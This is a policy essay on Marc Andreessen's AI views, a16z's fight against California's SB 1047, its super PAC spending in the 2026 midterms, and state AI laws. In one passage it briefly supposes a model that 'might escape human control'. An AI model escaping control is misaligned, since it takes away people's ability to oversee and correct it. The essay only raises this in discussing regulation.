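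Motives matter when someone asks to be taken on trust. If a safety researcher's only argument is "I've studied this for decades", it's reasonable to ask who pays the researcher. Motives also matter in judging a proposed law, because a company that asks for licensing may well want to keep out competitors. Andreessen was still pressing this point a month later. Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate A.I.* that he thought the loudest advocates of regulation were exploiting genuine concerns. Patel could have accepted nearly all of this without changing his mind about control.

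Andreessen also thought that people who build AI while warning about it are really boasting about how important their work is. Some may be, but Mowshowitz noted that the heads of all three major AI labs said they were building it because they believed in the risk. Although that explanation may be self-serving, it's at least as plausible as Andreessen's.

The same suspicion applies to Andreessen. TIME, citing The Information, reported that his firm had backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. Thompson began his Stratechery interview with Andreessen that June by saying he was wary of having venture capitalists on the show because they might just be promoting their investments. Readers who applied Andreessen's standard for salaried safety researchers to him would treat his essay as advertising. That would be just as unfair, and his argument about jobs is no worse for coming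 from an investor.

Mowshowitz had a kinder theory, that Andreessen, like the economist Tyler Cowen, thinks public debate can't handle nuance, so society has in effect a single dial for progress. On this view, anyone who asks for an exception for AI also turns the dial down for housing, energy and medicine, so people should cheer for progress everywhere, even with bad arguments. This fits the interview, where Andreessen treated nuclear power, fusion and universities as victims of the same obstruction. Mowshowitz thought the theory partly true and said he would turn such a dial up himself, even at some risk from AI. But it is also a guess about motives, and even if it's correct, it only explains why Andreessen might make a weak argument.

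### Does the race with China favor speed?

Andreessen wrote that China's government sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that vision abroad through its telecom networks, loans and apps. He answered with Ronald Reagan's line about the Cold War, "We win, they lose," by which he meant putting AI into the American economy as fast as possible.

Patel agreed that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous, but he thought much of the harm would come from China's probable neglect of alignment. If so, an American company that neglected alignment would create the same danger even if it beat China.

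One reader told Patel that he had this backwards. The reader argued that China's rulers will tolerate only AI that conforms to their political agenda, so they have more reason to solve alignment than loosely regulated American companies do. The reader feared that they would succeed.

The reader was probably right that China has an incentive to work on alignment, and Patel's assumption that it would ignore alignment looks careless. A state that wants to control its citizens is unlikely to want software it can't control. But China may not achieve that control, since a chatbot that avoids forbidden topics may still be hard to control at other tasks. The reader's correction also does little to support Andreessen, whose fear of Chinese AI assumes that China can control it. If governments need to control AI for it to be useful to them, the United States needs that control too, and alignment work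 is part of winning the race.

Speed and alignment conflict only when one takes time, money or people from the other. Mowshowitz mentioned a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to spend as much on making sure AI doesn't kill us as on making it more capable. Mowshowitz thought this was far more than even Anthropic was spending. An equal split would slow a company down unless the extra safety spending came from new money, and whether the delay is worth it depends mainly on how hard alignment turns out to be. Andreessen never discussed that because he had already ruled out the problem. His policy would do little harm if alignment is easy, but if it's hard and mistakes are permanent, a lead of a few months is worth much less than he supposed.

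### Did Andreessen answer?

Andreessen doesn't appear to have published a reply. According to Mowshowitz, Andreessen quickly blocked Patel on Twitter. Mowshowitz had expected this because Andreessen was known to block people over a single tweet. He thought that some of Patel's responses failed and that Patel had overlooked some obvious ones, but that the rest showed how badly Andreessen's claims contradicted one another.

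Andreessen kept making his case in friendlier settings. Ten days after the essay appeared, a16z posted a conversation about it between him and one of his partners, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). Two years later, according to the firm's summary of Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, he still thought AI was best understood as code, and he compared the worries about it to the debates over nuclear power. The comparison was a criticism, since he had told Patel that such debates ended in a ban.

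Andreessen was still as hopeful in 2026, judging by a16z's summaries of his interviews. In May, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive, and that people should think of it mainly as an aid to human thought, not a replacement for it. In June he talked to Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), named after slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Andreessen said that AI's largest effects were still to come, and that many of the biggest barriers were regulation, policy and infrastructure rather than the technology.

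In the April interview that Andreessen Horowitz re-released, Andreessen added one new argument, that the doomers expected change to come too fast. In 2023 he had said that AI could no more turn on people than a toaster could. If that were true, the speed of change wouldn't matter. A forecast about speed can at least be checked, and it allows that the doomers may be wrong only about the timing.

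## How did Andreessen's views turn into political activity?

In the interview, Andreessen talked about government mainly as an outside force that affects investors. Before the end of 2023, his firm had decided to fund political candidates. By late 2026, he and Horowitz had given $50 million to a group that wants Congress to override state AI laws, and President Trump had named Andreessen to an advisory council.

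### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen's June 2023 essay on AI reflected his broader techno-optimism, the view that technology is the main source of human progress and that slowing it does harm. He set out this view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023. He argued that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can keep supplying it. He wanted everyone in the world to use as much energy as rich countries do now, and then a thousand times more. He thought 50 billion people could live well. He also endorsed accelerationism, which in AI policy means developing the technology as fast as possible with little or no new regulation.

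Andreessen's best economic argument came from William Nordhaus, who estimated that inventors capture only about 2% of the value their inventions create. The rest goes to everyone else, so a rule that stops an invention mostly hurts the people who would have used it. But that figure is an average over past inventions, so it can't show whether a particular new one will do more good than harm.

Andreessen applied the most extreme form of this reasoning to AI, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling the resulting deaths "a form of murder." He has a serious point, because when a regulator delays a good medicine, nobody can name the patients it would have saved, so their deaths get too little attention. But he should also have counted the people a badly made system might kill. "Any deceleration" would even include a company holding back a model for a month to fix a fault.

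Andreessen then listed his enemies, which he said were bad ideas and not bad people, though he thought the people who held them suffered from "resentment, bitterness, and rage". He described a "demoralization campaign" lasting six decades, under names that included existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. He also listed bureaucracy, cartels, credentialed experts and the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that new things should wait until someone has shown they are safe. He said people had invented that principle to stop nuclear power, although historians usually trace it to West German environmental law of the 1970s, which dealt largely with air pollution.

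James Pethokoukis, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, agreed with the manifesto. Axios thought it hurt its own cause. That seems plausible, because the manifesto's list of enemies includes risk management, which airlines use to prevent crashes and which many people who want more nuclear plants also want at those plants.

Andreessen called techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy." Meyer (2023) disputed this in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Tech Policy Press published a more precise version of this criticism in December 2023, arguing that techno-optimism isn't partisan but does involve demands on government, chiefly for low taxes on venture capital profits and light regulation of the companies venture capitalists own.

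By then Andreessen's disclaimer was already out of date. On 14 December 2023, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that a16z would support candidates "for the first time". He described the firm as "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would support anyone who favored an optimistic future built on technology and oppose anyone who wanted to choke it off. He accepted some regulation and credited good rules with helping the internet grow in the 1990s. On AI, he wanted the law to govern how systems behave without regulating "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are arithmetic operations, and lawmakers use the number performed in training a model to identify the most powerful models.

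Horowitz's distinction works well if the danger comes from what people do with AI, because courts can punish them. But if a model itself might escape human control, as Patel feared, rules about its use could come too late.

### What had changed since the interview?

The interview records what Andreessen thought shortly before these events, though nothing suggests that it led to them. It already contained much of the manifesto. Andreessen told Patel that governments could outlaw innovation, that founders build things while managers obstruct them, and that universities had become a cartel. The manifesto later listed Burnham, his source on managers, among its "patron saints".

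His opponents had changed, however. In the interview they were managers, regulators and university administrators, and he mentioned neither China nor people who worry about AI safety. He brought China into his argument in the June essay, while in the manifesto he wrote more vaguely of democracies losing to "autocratic rivals".

He had also become less resigned. He had told Patel that if innovation were all outlawed, "at a societal level we will deserve the result", and that it would be "a bummer for us". He had thought it impossible that fusion power would be legal in the United States. In October he predicted that the ideas that had "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission would be used against fusion next, but added, "We should not let them." He put this change into practice by paying for elections, which nothing in the interview had suggested he would do.

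### The fight over California's SB 1047

The firm soon opposed SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener that passed the state senate on 21 May 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and used more than a set amount of computing power. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue if their carelessness led to mass deaths or comparable disasters.

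In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) argued against the bill on a16z's behalf. He objected that developers would be liable for how other people used or modified their models, and would have to vouch for a model before training it. Fortune (2024) reported that a16z also expected the bill to "stifle open-source AI development" and hurt small businesses.

The last complaint was a16z's strongest argument. Hardly any startup spends $100 million on training a model, but many build on models that larger companies release for free, and a company that feared lawsuits might stop releasing them. Wiener's side could answer that a developer can't recall a model after giving it away, so it should find out before release whether the model could help someone cause mass deaths.

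On 1 July Wiener published a letter about "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator. In its reply of 2 August, a16z (2024) called his intentions laudable but predicted that the bill would hold back investment and weaken America's technological lead. *Lies and deception*, an article attacking a16z's campaign as misleading, also criticized a letter from startup founders that Y Combinator had organized. The founders claimed that developers could go to jail merely for failing to foresee misuse of their software, which the article called flatly untrue.

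Andreessen's theory about "bootleggers" fit this case poorly. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which sided with the bill's supporters, three of the largest AI developers (OpenAI, Meta and Google) opposed the bill, as a16z did. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after changes to the text.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. One of his reasons, similar to Horowitz's distinction, was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone was using them for something risky. OpenAI, Google and Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, so nobody can say how much a16z's campaign contributed to the veto.

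### Backing Trump

On 5 July 2024, during that fight, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policies "the #1 threat to Little Tech", meaning startups. This was a change from the 2023 interview, when Patel asked what would most likely cause a16z two decades of mediocre returns and Andreessen said bad investments.

Later that month both founders endorsed Trump. Fortune (2024) reported that they believed the Biden administration's use of regulatory power threatened to crush startups and could send the United States the way of Germany or even Argentina. Andreessen also objected strongly to Biden's proposal to tax very rich people on investment gains they hadn't yet cashed in. The tax would have hit founders and investors whose wealth is mostly in shares they can't easily sell, so he had both business and personal reasons to oppose it.

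A firm can more easily choose a candidate based on one issue in a race for Congress than in a race for president, because a president comes with policies on everything else. For example, Andreessen had told Patel he feared a shortage of basic research, and in 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, a main funder of such research, by more than half.

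Andreessen gained a formal role in March 2026. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named him among the first 13 members of a council on science and technology, as Fortune (2026) reported on 25 March. The council gives advice but doesn't make policy. Andreessen had defended Little Tech, and his partner had complained that Big Tech was already well represented in Washington, but the other members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of a nuclear company, Oklo, and a fusion company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, are also members. Andreessen had described their industries to Patel as illegal or bound to be.

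The journalist Robert Wright has criticized the influence of accelerationists in Washington. Andreessen's appointment gives that criticism some basis, because he advises the government on technologies his firm invests in, although the appointment doesn't show that the government takes his advice.

### Leading the Future

a16z's largest known bet on AI politics is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, found in official filings that Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost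 in South Carolina*. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Anthropic gives its money to a nonprofit affiliated with the network, on condition that it isn't spent on elections, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

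Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that a16z also helped fund. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described the method as building a huge reserve, punishing candidates who favor unwelcome regulation, and rewarding friends in both parties. The clearest target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Before the Democratic primary in June 2026, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally.

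After that, the spending fell. Sledge counted $50.7 million from the two networks in the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

The network lost the close race on which it spent the most. Sataua reported that its Republican arm and a super PAC that promotes data centers spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. (Stan described both groups as linked to Leading the Future.) Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. The network also lost in Montana, where it had spent $590,428 on a Republican candidate for the House. In Florida, its Democratic arm backed Jared Moskowitz, who won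 even though Public First spent more than three times as much on his opponent.

Crypto money did no better. Molly White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that about half of the $154.5 million from Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, had gone to losing candidates. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already favored and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the two industries' super PACs together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election.

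These losses are weak evidence that voters rejected a16z's views on AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) notes that Democrats won control of Congress. Many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Local votes on data centers are better evidence of a backlash, because voters restricted them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But these measures were about buildings, electricity and water, and someone can oppose a data center next door without having any view on how governments should regulate AI models.

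### Who should regulate AI?

The spending was meant to change who makes the rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes it as an effort to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. The argument for a national standard is reasonable, since a startup with ten employees can't easily follow fifty different laws. But if Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, AI would be mostly unregulated.

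In July 2025, the month before Leading the Future launched, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and the main state AI safety laws are still going ahead.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's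 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In September 2026, six large companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under a voluntary White House accord.

a16z has therefore not got its single national rulebook, and the states are still regulating how companies develop AI as well as how people use it. It has done better on how strict the rules are. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, where SB 1047 would have made developers liable for disasters, and the federal commitments are voluntary. New York's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out nearly every startup.
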